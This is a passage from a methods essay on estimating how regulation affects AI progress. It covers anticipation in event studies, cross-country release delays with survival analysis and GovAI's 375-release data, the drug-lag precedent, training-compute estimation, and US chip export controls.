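Here that is −6 − (−10) = +4. Using the average of all six earlier years as the "before" figure gives another answer, −2.3, because that average mixes normal years with depressed ones.

The first researcher should have suspected a problem, because the leads in the year-7 column fall from +10 to 0 before the law applies. But the cause of that fall can't be determined from the leads alone. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) expresses the change in the gap from one early year to the next as the sum of two unknowns, the change in anticipation and the divergence that would have happened without the law. An investment boom in the comparison country from year 4 to year 6 would produce the same leads, and then the estimate of −6 would be wrong too.

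Timing can help distinguish anticipation from other causes. In the invented series, the gap stays at −10 for three years and widens in the year of the proposal, as anticipation would predict. If it had widened steadily since year 1, the law could not explain the early widening, because nobody had proposed it yet. It also helps to check which companies responded. Anticipation should be strongest among the companies the law would affect most, whereas a general investment boom elsewhere should also affect their unregulated neighbours.

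If the researcher knows roughly when companies began to respond, the simplest correction is to move the base year back. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) calls the underlying assumption limited anticipation, meaning that companies may respond early, but by no more than a known number of periods. In the example, a three-year window moves the base to year 3 and makes the estimate −6. If the window is uncertain, *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* instead sets limits on how large the anticipation effect could have been. If the researcher assumes only that anticipation had left the country with between 0 and 10 fewer models by year 6, the rule's effect in years 7 and 8 is between +4 and −6, so the data do not show whether it was positive or negative.

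The usual test of the leads checks whether each confidence interval includes zero, but it has the low power that Roth and colleagues warn about. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) recommends equivalence testing instead. The researcher first sets the largest divergence that would be harmless, say 2 models a year, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. A lead of 1 with an interval from −5 to 7 passes the usual test but fails this one, because the interval includes divergences larger than 2.

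*Two-stage differences in differences* cites work by Sun and Abraham showing that the leads can differ from zero despite parallel trends if countries adopt rules in different years and the effect varies between countries. This happens because each coefficient picks up effects from other years. A study that pooled the AI Act with Chinese and American rules would therefore need a newer estimator. The problem does not arise in a study of the Act alone, because its dates are the same throughout the EU.

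### A price control that never became law

The clearest test of anticipation is a proposed rule that never becomes law, because any effect must come from people expecting the rule. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Health Security Act, which would have limited the prices of new breakthrough drugs in the US, but Congress never passed it. *Pharmaceutical R&D Spending and Threats of Price Regulation* (Golec, Hegde and Vernon, 2009) estimated that the proposal reduced drug companies' research spending by about $1 billion.

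An earlier draft, *Pharmaceutical Stock Price Reactions to Price Constraint Threats and Firm-Level R&D Spending* (Golec, Hegde and Vernon, 2005), uses share prices to find out when investors began to expect the law. It lists eleven pieces of news, from Clinton's first outline of a health plan in January 1992 to the detailed plan in September 1993, and measures how the shares of 111 drug and biotechnology companies moved in the eleven trading days around each. It leaves out events that surprised nobody, such as Clinton's acceptance of the Democratic nomination. After adjustment for the wider market, the shares fell by a total of 45.5% around the eleven events.

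Next they predicted each company's normal research spending from its sales, assets, cash flow and similar financial data, and compared that with its actual spending. For this step they used share-price reactions to only the last four events, which were more closely tied to the bill. Companies whose shares had fallen more tended to spend less than predicted. The estimated reduction in research spending in the draft is 5.3% for 1994.

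The evidence for some effect is fairly good, but the size is uncertain. The estimate is $1.6 billion in the draft's abstract and $1 billion in the published version. Across all 111 companies, average spending was below the prediction in 1993 but above it in 1994 and 1995, so the result depends more on differences between companies than on a visible fall in total spending. The draft also reports an objection by Ellison and Mullin, who thought the bill would mainly move money from drug companies to patients, with little effect on research.

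Some companies responded by trying to prevent the law. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on lower prices*, found that the drug companies most vulnerable to price regulation were more likely to do this, most notably by coordinating on a particular percentage price rise in 1993. AI developers could similarly adopt voluntary safety tests to make a law seem unnecessary. The burden of those tests would come before any law, so a study that started on the law's official date would miss it.

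Share prices are less useful for dating AI rules than for dating drug price controls. Much of a drug company's value depends on the future price of its medicines, so news about price controls moves its shares sharply. News about an AI law is only a small influence on the share price of a company such as Alphabet, Google's owner.

### When progress causes regulation

Regulation may affect AI progress, but it is also affected by it. The European Commission introduced its 2021 proposal by saying that the EU had to act "faced with the rapid technological development of AI". In the US, according to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), the Trump administration opposed AI regulation until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws alarmed officials, and the White House began to consider compulsory testing before release.

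This reverse causation can hide a real slowdown. Suppose the frontier improves by 8 ECI points a year, then speeds up to 15, and a government passes a law in response. The rate is 12 with the law and would have stayed at 15 without it. The law therefore slows progress by 3 points a year, but comparing 12 with the old rate of 8 would make it look like the law added 4.

Estimates can also overstate the slowdown. If one exceptional year of 25 points prompts the law and progress would have returned to 15 anyway, a careless analyst will blame the law for a loss of 10. Weak performance can also change rules. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the 2026 postponement as part of the Commission's drive for competitiveness. If governments relax their rules because local AI companies are struggling, light regulation will coincide with weak companies, and regulation will look less harmful than it is.

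Deadlines set long in advance reduce the problem. The Act had already set the date of 2 August 2025 by July 2024, so AI progress in the summer of 2025 could not have caused it. This helps with short-term comparisons around the deadline, but the decision to regulate at all was still a response to progress.

The postponement offers another way to estimate the rule's effect, because delays in writing standards have little to do with how fast AI improves. The main high-risk duties moved back by 16 months, while those for general-purpose models kept their date. A researcher could compare European companies that make high-risk systems with those that make other AI software, before and after November 2025. If the coming duties had been holding back high-risk products, development of those products should have sped up once a delay became likely. The competitiveness motive for the delay weakens this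 comparison, because the companies that gained from it may also have been those in most difficulty.

### Recording how strong a rule is

Many comparisons use a variable that equals 1 if a country has an AI law and 0 otherwise. For the EU, this variable would have the same value in September 2024, when none of the AI Act's duties applied, as in September 2026, when the Commission could impose large fines.

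Existing databases help with the first step, dividing a law into its parts. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* classifies the postponement under testing requirements for AI development and records the level of government responsible. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) labels the AI Act by theme and by the incentives it gives companies to comply. These labels describe what a rule contains, but a researcher still has to judge how demanding it is.

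For general-purpose models, one could score the AI Act 0 before August 2025, 1 once duties applied and 2 once the Commission could enforce them. Replacing the yes-or-no variable with this score gives an effect per step, but it assumes that both steps have the same effect. Suppose that annual releases fall by 1 when duties begin and by another 5 when enforcement begins. With equal numbers of observations at each level, the regression would estimate a fall of 3 per step, which is too large for duties and too small for enforcement. Separate variables for duties and enforcement would recover the 1 and the 5.

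The threat of a fine also depends on how likely companies think they are to pay it. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. If its managers see a 5% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $30 million, and at a 0.5% chance it is $3 million. The Act also exempts some open-source models from certain duties, and companies that make only minor changes to someone else's model do not take on the developer's duties.

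For frontier labs, the most informative measure is probably the difference between what a rule requires and what each lab was already doing. Card and Krueger did this in their minimum-wage study by calculating how much each restaurant would have to raise its starting wage to reach the new minimum. Suppose a law requires 60 days of testing before release. A lab that already tests for 50 days has to add 10, and one that tests for 10 days has to add 50. If the law causes delays, they should be longer at the second lab. Researchers can therefore compare labs even when the law covers all of them.

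The researcher should measure those existing practices as they stood before labs began to expect the law. According to the Commission, most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice and are implementing it. A researcher who surveyed their testing today would find that the Act requires little they do not already do, even if they adopted much of that testing because they expected the Act.

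## Comparing release dates across countries

Access delay is the easiest of the three outcomes to measure. Companies announce their release dates and often release the same model in several countries, so a researcher can compare one model's release dates across countries instead of comparing different labs' models. It is harder to decide what counts as a release, account for models that were never released in some countries, and work out why a company waited.

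### Listing the releases

The list has to include every model, even the many released everywhere on the same day. A list compiled from news stories about delays would show how long the delays were, but not how common.

For each model, the researcher records a release date in each market, separately for the consumer product (a website or app) and for the API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. The two dates can be far apart. GovAI found that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus became available through the API to European and American developers on the same day, but the web app came to the EU 71 days later.

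Researchers also need a rule for dating partial releases, preferably one they write down before looking at the dates. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, reports that Google's AI Overviews (written summaries above the search results) arrived in the EU nine months after the US, and in only eight member states. Meta's assistant arrived 18 months after its US release. McKay, in *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, describes the European version as "intelligent chat" in six languages, without many of the American features. Recording the dates of both first and full access avoids having to choose between them.

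The count also depends on whether each size of a model is treated as a separate release, because developers often publish several sizes on the same day. A company that withholds one family of five sizes and releases five single-size models as usual has withheld half its models but one-sixth of its model families.

Deciding what caused each delay takes the most judgement. Useful categories include data protection law, competition law, AI-specific law, a shortage of computing power, missing language support and an unfinished product. The researcher should also note the evidence for each decision, such as a regulator's order, a company's statement or the timing alone.

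Two people should code the cases without seeing each other's answers. Even then, a high rate of agreement can mislead if one cause dominates. Suppose each coder blames regulation for 56 of 68 cases. They would agree on about 71% of cases by chance. If they actually agree on 60 cases, or 88%, then Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.6. This means their agreement is only about 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

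### Waits that have not ended

Suppose a company releases ten models in the US. Eight reach the EU the same day, one arrives after 71 days, and one has still not arrived when the study ends. Averaging the nine known waits gives 7.9 days, but this leaves out the tenth model, whose wait may be the longest. The researcher knows only that this wait is longer than the time from the model's US release to the end of the study.

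Survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed to study how long patients live, uses that partial knowledge. A survival curve shows the share of models still waiting after each number of days. The usual formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies together one term for each day on which any model arrived:

share still waiting = product of (1 − arrivals that day ÷ models still waiting just before)

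| Days after US release | Waiting just before | Arrivals | Share still waiting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 1 − 8/10 = 20% |
| 71 | 2 | 1 | 20% × (1 − 1/2) = 10% |
| End of study | 1 | 0 | 10% |

The area under the curve is the average wait up to a chosen limit. Over the first year it is 43.6 days, more than five times the average of the known waits. Over two years it rises to 80.1 days because the missing model keeps adding to the total. A study should therefore state the limit it uses.

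The formula also handles recent models, which the researcher has watched for less time. But it becomes unreliable when few models are left in the calculation. If the tenth model had come out in the US only 40 days before the study ended, it would drop out of the calculation at day 40. Only one model would then be left just before day 71, and its arrival would take the curve to zero, implying that every model arrives within 71 days.

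That calculation assumes that models the researcher stopped tracking would have been released at the same rate as others that had waited as long. The assumption is wrong for a model that a company has publicly decided to withhold, and doubtful for an old model that a successor has replaced. It is better to count withholding and replacement as separate outcomes. Since most models have no delay, it also helps to report the share of models delayed separately from the length of the delays.

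### GovAI's 375 releases

The largest study of this kind is GovAI's, which covers releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Its main results, relative to the US, are:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delays to the model ranked highest on the ECI at the time | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | none |

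GovAI counts 68 cases of delay or non-release. This total appears to add the EU and UK cases together (11% of 375 is about 41, and 7% is about 26), so a model delayed or not released in both would count twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as limited computing power, language support and products that were not ready. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its restrictions on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced more difficulty than those that handle text.

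The average of 11% depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. Meta had the highest rate of the four. If it had made a quarter of all the releases, for example, the average for the other three would be only 6%. The 68 cases are also not independent, because one decision by a legal department can hold back several models.

European users were also rarely cut off from the best model available. The one exception was a 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus. At the 8 ECI points a year that Epoch AI measured for that period, the frontier would advance by about 1.6 points in 71 days. The actual loss to European users was the difference between Opus and the best model they could already use, which may have been less than 1.6 points.

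Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests this happened because the companies had become more commercial, with better legal teams and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was delayed in the EU or the UK.

Five months is a short period, though. The dataset averages about four releases a month, or 20 in five months. If each still had an 11% chance of delay, there would be a 10% chance of seeing no delays. Companies probably release models faster now, and with 40 releases the chance falls to 1%. Releases that share a decision aren't independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than either figure suggests.

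GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release. This is weak evidence that the Act has no effect, since its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them. At the average rate, those months would contain about 39 releases. If the Act delayed 5% of releases on average, a researcher would expect to find two delays among those 39 and would have a 14% chance of finding none. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

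### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

GovAI inferred the causes of delays from public sources. For many delays, the main source is the company, which may be campaigning against the law it blames. GovAI's summary is cautious about causes, but public statements about the study can sound more certain. Markeviciute quotes John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, as saying that European regulation "led frontier AI companies to sometimes delay model releases".

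Meta is the hardest case. In July 2024 it said it would withhold a multimodal Llama model, which handles images and sound as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). That September, it drafted an open letter calling for clearer data rules, which more than 50 companies signed. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, writes that many European policymakers believe American companies delay products to make a political point.

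The companies answer that they are being prudent, and point to the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. A mistake could be expensive, since Jackson puts the maximum fine under the AI Act at 7% of worldwide turnover. Lobbying by staying out of a market of 448 million people would also be expensive. That argument is weaker for Llama, because Meta gives the model away and so loses little direct revenue by withholding it. This small loss would help explain Meta's high rate whether its motive was caution or politics.

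A regulator's account of a delay is better evidence than a company's. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, after a delay over the GDPR, and the Irish data protection authority confirmed that Google had made changes first. According to Akin Gump (2023), a law firm, the changes let users see how Google used their data, opt out of some uses, and control whether it saved their conversations. Because Google made specific changes to the product before launch, the delay is hard to dismiss as a political gesture.

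Another test is whether a company delays only the products that a law covers. In June 2026 Apple said that the Digital Markets Act prevented it from launching Siri AI, its new assistant, in the EU. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) lists the affected devices as iPhones, Apple Watches and iPads, and does not mention Macs. An earlier set of Apple's AI features also came to European Macs before iPhones and iPads. The Act's obligations apply to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's, so the pattern fits Apple's explanation. It also fits the political explanation, because Apple would hold back the same devices if it wanted to put pressure on the Commission.

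Apple (2026) says it offered to build an intermediary through which rival assistants could safely use the same features, and to introduce it over 18 months, but that the Commission accepted none of its proposals. Whether the law or Apple's terms caused the delay depends on whether those proposals would have met the law's requirements. Release dates cannot show whether they would have.

Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that people are not missing out on a delayed product if the company cannot guarantee that it is lawful. He is judging whether the delay is worthwhile, and regulation could still have caused it.

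If a company would have released a model on day 0 without the law, the law caused the delay, whether the company was complying, being cautious or bargaining. The company's motive matters more for predicting what would shorten the delay than for estimating its size. Clear guidance should help a cautious company release sooner, but a company holding out for a weaker law may keep waiting.

A study can show how much its results depend on company statements by reporting regulation's share with and without the cases that rest only on those statements. For example, if 20 of the 56 cases attributed to regulation rested only on company statements, regulation's share would be between 53% (36 of 68) and 82% (56 of 68).

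### Similar law in the EU and the UK

The UK kept the GDPR on similar terms after leaving the EU, so comparing the two markets shows something about enforcement.

*AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025) follows one dispute in the EU and the UK. In May 2024 Meta told users that it would train its models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. The privacy group noyb complained to 11 national authorities on 6 June, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan in the EU at the Irish regulator's request. Meta also paused the plan in the UK.

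Meta announced on 13 September, 91 days after the EU pause, that it could go ahead in the UK. It had simplified the process for users to object and given them more time to do so. The British regulator did not formally approve the plan, and Meta remained responsible for showing that it complied with the law. In the EU, the Irish regulator referred the general legal questions to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The board published its opinion on 17 December, 186 days after the pause, and left each authority to apply it to individual cases. The matter was still unresolved in the EU when Arnal's article appeared in March 2025.

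Arnal blames the number of authorities. The EU has 27 national ones, and Germany has another 16 for its states. Adding Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply the same law, gives up to 46 interpretations. GovAI similarly attributes the higher rate in the EU to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules.

The difference between 11% and 7% amounts to about 15 of the 375 releases. It does not measure the whole effect of the GDPR, because the UK has that law too. Some of the difference may also have causes other than enforcement, since the Digital Markets Act applies only in the EU and a company may need to support more languages there. Companies sometimes plan a single European launch, however. If problems in Brussels or Dublin also delayed some British releases, they raised the UK's rate, and the difference understates the effect of EU enforcement.

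The legal question in the Meta dispute stayed open for 91 days. The dispute was about training data, so this period is not an access delay, but a company could reasonably wait for the answer before releasing a model.

### The American baseline in 2026

Studies of access delay usually treat the US release date as the date a model would have come out without regulation. This assumption was reasonable while the US did little to control releases, but it has not been safe since June 2026.

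On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US issued an order that led the company to switch off both models for everyone. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners. The order covered foreign nationals inside the US as well as abroad, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

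Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the danger because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
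| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a few partners |
| 12 June | Switched off worldwide | Switched off worldwide |
| 26 June | Still off | US approves access for some American organisations |
| 30 June | US lifts export controls | US lifts export controls |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back, with talks continuing on access for more partners |

A table of release dates would give Fable 5 an EU delay of zero, although nobody in Europe or the US could use it for 18 full days. Researchers have to count days of availability to capture a withdrawal. Fable 5 was available on 12 of the 30 days from 9 June, counting 12 June as a day of availability. It was also slightly different for users when it returned, because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

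Mythos 5 creates the opposite problem, a European delay caused by an American decision. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government's letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to restore the model to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For some days, American organisations could therefore have a model that European ones could not. A researcher who assumed that European law explains every European delay would wrongly attribute this one to the EU.

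OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the general public late in both places. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners at the US government's request. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview had about 20 partners and ended when the Commerce Department cleared a wide release in early July. A June executive order also set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it.

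The problem for the method is simple arithmetic:

measured EU delay = EU wait − US wait

If American testing delays a finished model by 30 days and European paperwork delays it by 40, Europe's measured delay relative to the US is 10 days. If the American tests lengthen to 40 days, the measured delay falls to zero, even though European users wait as long as before. Using Canada or Japan as the baseline would not help where a US order applies worldwide. It is better to count each market's wait from the day the lab finished the model, if the lab will disclose that date.

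Trusted-access programmes, which give a model only to selected organisations, need their own column. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would use its AI Act powers from August 2026 to get access if necessary. The AI Act could therefore shorten the wait for access, at least for regulators.

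### The drug lag

Economists and doctors had a similar argument about medicines in the 1970s. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, the US began to require proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Critics said American patients now waited longer for new drugs than British ones did, and called the difference the "drug lag".

*Introduction of New Therapeutic Drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), by the pharmacologist William Wardell, compared the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Drugs that reached both countries more often arrived in Britain first, and nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as only in the US. As with AI models, the products that never reached one of the countries were an important part of the result.

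Britain, the baseline in Wardell's comparison, also regulated drugs. It had set up a drug safety committee after thalidomide, although submissions were voluntary at first. The comparison therefore measured the effect of stricter regulation relative to looser regulation.

Not every missing drug was a loss. Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the US, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. Counting delayed products gives practolol the same weight as a life-saving drug. Counting delayed AI models has the same problem if a small Llama model counts as much as the best model in the world.

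The causes of delay were in one respect easier to identify for drugs, because a company could not sell a new drug in the US until the regulator approved it. Researchers could in principle separate the time before the company applied from the time the regulator took to decide. The EU has no such approval step for general-purpose AI models, so a European delay is formally the company's own decision, which makes its cause hard to code. The American clearance of GPT-5.6 is closer to a drug approval. If such clearances become routine, their dates will make it easier to identify what caused a delay.

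To find out whether companies were inventing fewer drugs, which the drug lag did not itself show, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the number of new drugs per dollar of research in the US and Britain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Between the early and late 1960s, this number fell about sixfold in the US and about threefold in Britain. Britain had not adopted the American law, so its decline suggests that much of the American decline had other causes. The law might explain the rest, roughly a factor of two.

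### From access to pace

As the example of the Californian lab showed, a delay in access slows progress at the frontier only if it takes away something the lab needs to build its next model.

Release delays could slow capability progress by reducing labs' revenue, but delays of the size GovAI found would probably reduce it too little to matter. Suppose that a lab earns 20% of its revenue in the EU, that 11% of its models arrive there 71 days late, and that it earns nothing from those models in the EU until they arrive. If every model brings in the same revenue, the lab loses 0.2 × 0.11 × 71/365, or about 0.4% of a year's revenue. This is probably an overestimate, because many customers would pay for an older model in the meantime. The loss could be larger if a company never releases a model in Europe, or if the delayed model earns far more than the others.

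The staff time that regulation takes up could matter more than delayed releases. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a law requiring similar work would draw on the same people. If they would otherwise have been improving the next model, capability progress would slow even if Fable 5 came out in every country on the same day.

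Access rules can also slow a lab's own research. The order of 12 June covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If some of them were using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to write code or run experiments, the order could have slowed work on the next model, even though the measured EU delay for Fable 5 was zero. The effect would depend on how many employees lost access and how much better the two models were than the ones they could still use. Estimating it would require Anthropic's internal records.

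## Comparing the computing power used to train models

Researchers compare training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, to find out whether a rule led companies to train smaller models. Release dates do not show this. A rule that restricts chips or makes large training runs more expensive should affect training compute first. Most leading developers keep the number secret, so outsiders have to estimate it.

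### Estimating training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. One counts operations from the size of the model and its data. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, which gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

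If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

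Epoch AI's *Records* applies both methods to Llama 2-70B, using figures that Meta published. The first formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. The second method uses the 1.72 million chip-hours Meta reported, on chips with a peak speed of about 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, it gives 7.7 × 10²³ operations, within 10% of the first estimate. If utilisation could be between 30% and 50%, the second estimate would range from 5.8 to 9.7 × 10²³.

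When a developer discloses neither set of numbers, Epoch AI can infer a model's compute from how much compute other models with similar benchmark scores used. In a study of regulation, this method could hide the effect being measured. Suppose a rule halves a lab's compute and the lab makes up the loss with better training methods. Its scores would stay the same, and so would the inferred compute.

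Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they could be, with 90% confidence. The last column below converts those possible errors into time, using the 4.8-fold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI found for leading models outside China.

| Label | Possible error in either direction | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 18 months |
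| Speculative | factor of 31 | 26 months |

GPT-4 is in the speculative group, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained it and on what hardware.

In December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Kaplan said that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

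In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov revised an earlier estimate of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, which assumed the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips. Nesov now guesses 25,000 chips, using a more precise number format that halves the operations each chip performs per second. Together, these changes cut the estimate fourfold, to about 0.75 × 10²⁶, a difference equal to almost 11 months of growth. Nesov also notes that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may have used more than 10²⁶.

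### Which models enter the database

Most comparisons between countries rely on Epoch AI's database of 3,731 models, which has a compute figure for only 38% of them. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of the models as notable. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a notable model meets at least one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost of more than $1 million, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher
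- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised task
- historical significance, or similar importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Several of these criteria select successful models, which biases the comparison if a rule makes models less successful. Suppose a country's developers train five models with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁴ operations, and only those with at least 4 × 10²⁴ cost enough to be notable. The three notable models have a geometric mean (an average suited to quantities that grow multiplicatively) of 8 × 10²⁴. A rule then halves the compute of all five. Only two models still qualify, with 4 and 8 × 10²⁴, and their geometric mean is 5.7 × 10²⁴, which is a fall of 29% instead of the true 50%.

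Using the whole database reduces this problem, but less prominent models can take months to appear in it. If a study uses data up to last month, an apparent recent drop in the number of small models may only be due to this delay.

The database lists each model under the country of the organisation that developed it, regardless of where the model was trained. Epoch AI lists the United Kingdom for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, because its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) follows the same convention, so its national totals count systems by where their developers are based. A rule on data centres could move every large training run out of a country without changing that country's total, as long as the companies kept their headquarters there.

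### A regression on the logarithm of compute

Because compute grows multiplicatively, a difference-in-differences study should use its logarithm. For model m from country i in year t, the regression is

log₁₀ C(m,i,t) = λ(i) + γ(t) + β × D(i,t) + ε(m,i,t)

C is training compute, and D equals 1 for the regulated country once the rule applies and 0 otherwise. As in the event-study regression, λ and γ are constants for each country and each year. The rule multiplies compute by 10^β, so a β of −0.3 means that models use about half the compute they would have used without the rule, and a β of −1 means a tenth.

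One missing model can completely change the estimate. The invented example below uses base-10 logarithms averaged across models, so 24.5 means about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The regulated country releases four models after the rule. Three have published values of 24.5 each. The fourth used 10²⁶ operations, but its developer keeps that figure secret.

| | Before | After | Change | β | Apparent effect on compute |
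|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison country | 24.5 | 25.5 | +1.0 | | |
| Regulated country, secret model missing | 24.0 | 24.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 68% lower |
| Regulated country, secret model included | 24.0 | 24.875 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 25% lower |

If the secret model had used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, β would be zero. Developers are most secretive about their largest models, so a researcher cannot assume that the missing values resemble the published ones. The researcher can instead repeat the regression with a high and a low guess for each important model whose compute is missing. If the sign of β changes, the data are not sufficient to answer the question.

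Errors in the estimates matter less if they stay constant. If outsiders overestimate American compute by a factor of two both before and after a Chinese rule, the subtraction removes the error. But secrecy has increased over time. If outsiders estimated American compute correctly before the rule and overestimated it by a factor of two afterwards, β would be 0.3 too low, and a rule with no effect would seem to have halved Chinese compute. Kaplan's statement suggests that this is a real risk for studies that include recent Claude models in the comparison group.

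### Chip controls and Chinese compute

US chip export controls are the best available test of this method, because they restrict compute directly. In October 2022, the US introduced broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. If researchers cannot detect the effect of those controls in compute data, they are unlikely to detect the effect of documentation duties under the EU AI Act.

Epoch AI used data up to January 2025 to compare trends in training compute in China and elsewhere. It used the whole database rather than only the notable models, because Chinese models had been less likely to count as notable. It took the ten models trained with the most compute at each point in time and kept those that handle language, which left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. It then fitted a line to the logarithm of compute over time in each group, allowing each line to change slope at most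 once.

The preferred fit shows compute growing 2.9-fold a year in China since late 2021 and 4.8-fold elsewhere. Other reasonable choices give a smaller difference:

| Choice | Growth per year in China | Growth per year elsewhere | Ground lost by China over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit, top ten models | 2.9× | 4.8× | factor of 2.7 |
| Fit chosen by one statistical criterion alone | 3.5× | 4.3× | factor of 1.5 |
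| Top model only | 3.1× | 4.2× | factor of 1.8 |

Chinese compute grew more slowly in all three, but the timing does not match the start of the controls. In the preferred fit, the Chinese trend bends in October 2021, a year before the controls began. In the alternative fit, it jumps in April 2021. A likely explanation is that Chinese developers had been catching up from a low starting point, and their growth slowed as they got closer to the leaders. The method allows only one bend, so it could also have missed a second one in 2022 or 2023. The controls may have slowed growth, but the slower growth is weak evidence that they did.

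A difference-in-differences study would also have trouble with parallel trends, because China's training compute was growing unusually fast in the years before the controls. The controls may have affected the comparison group too. If Nvidia sold American companies some of the chips it could not sell to Chinese ones, the controls raised American compute, and the difference between the countries overstates what China lost.

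Any estimate measures export controls as enforced, and strict enforcement could have a much larger effect. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly a million of them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes US policy as a choice between stronger enforcement and a more transactional approach to China. Either would change how strong the controls are in practice, so a study should record the date of its estimate.

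### What happened to firms on the Entity List

Researchers have better data on the finances of Chinese companies than on their compute. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) studied the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence. The government refuses these licences by default for most of the Chinese firms on the list.

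Albertson and colleagues found 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, but only 149 had enough financial data. They compared these with unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries from 2012 to 2024, using a form of difference-in-differences for firms that join the list in different years. On average, over the five years after listing:

| Outcome | Effect of listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
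| Total assets | −36% |
| Employment | −33% |
| Profit and solvency | no significant effect |

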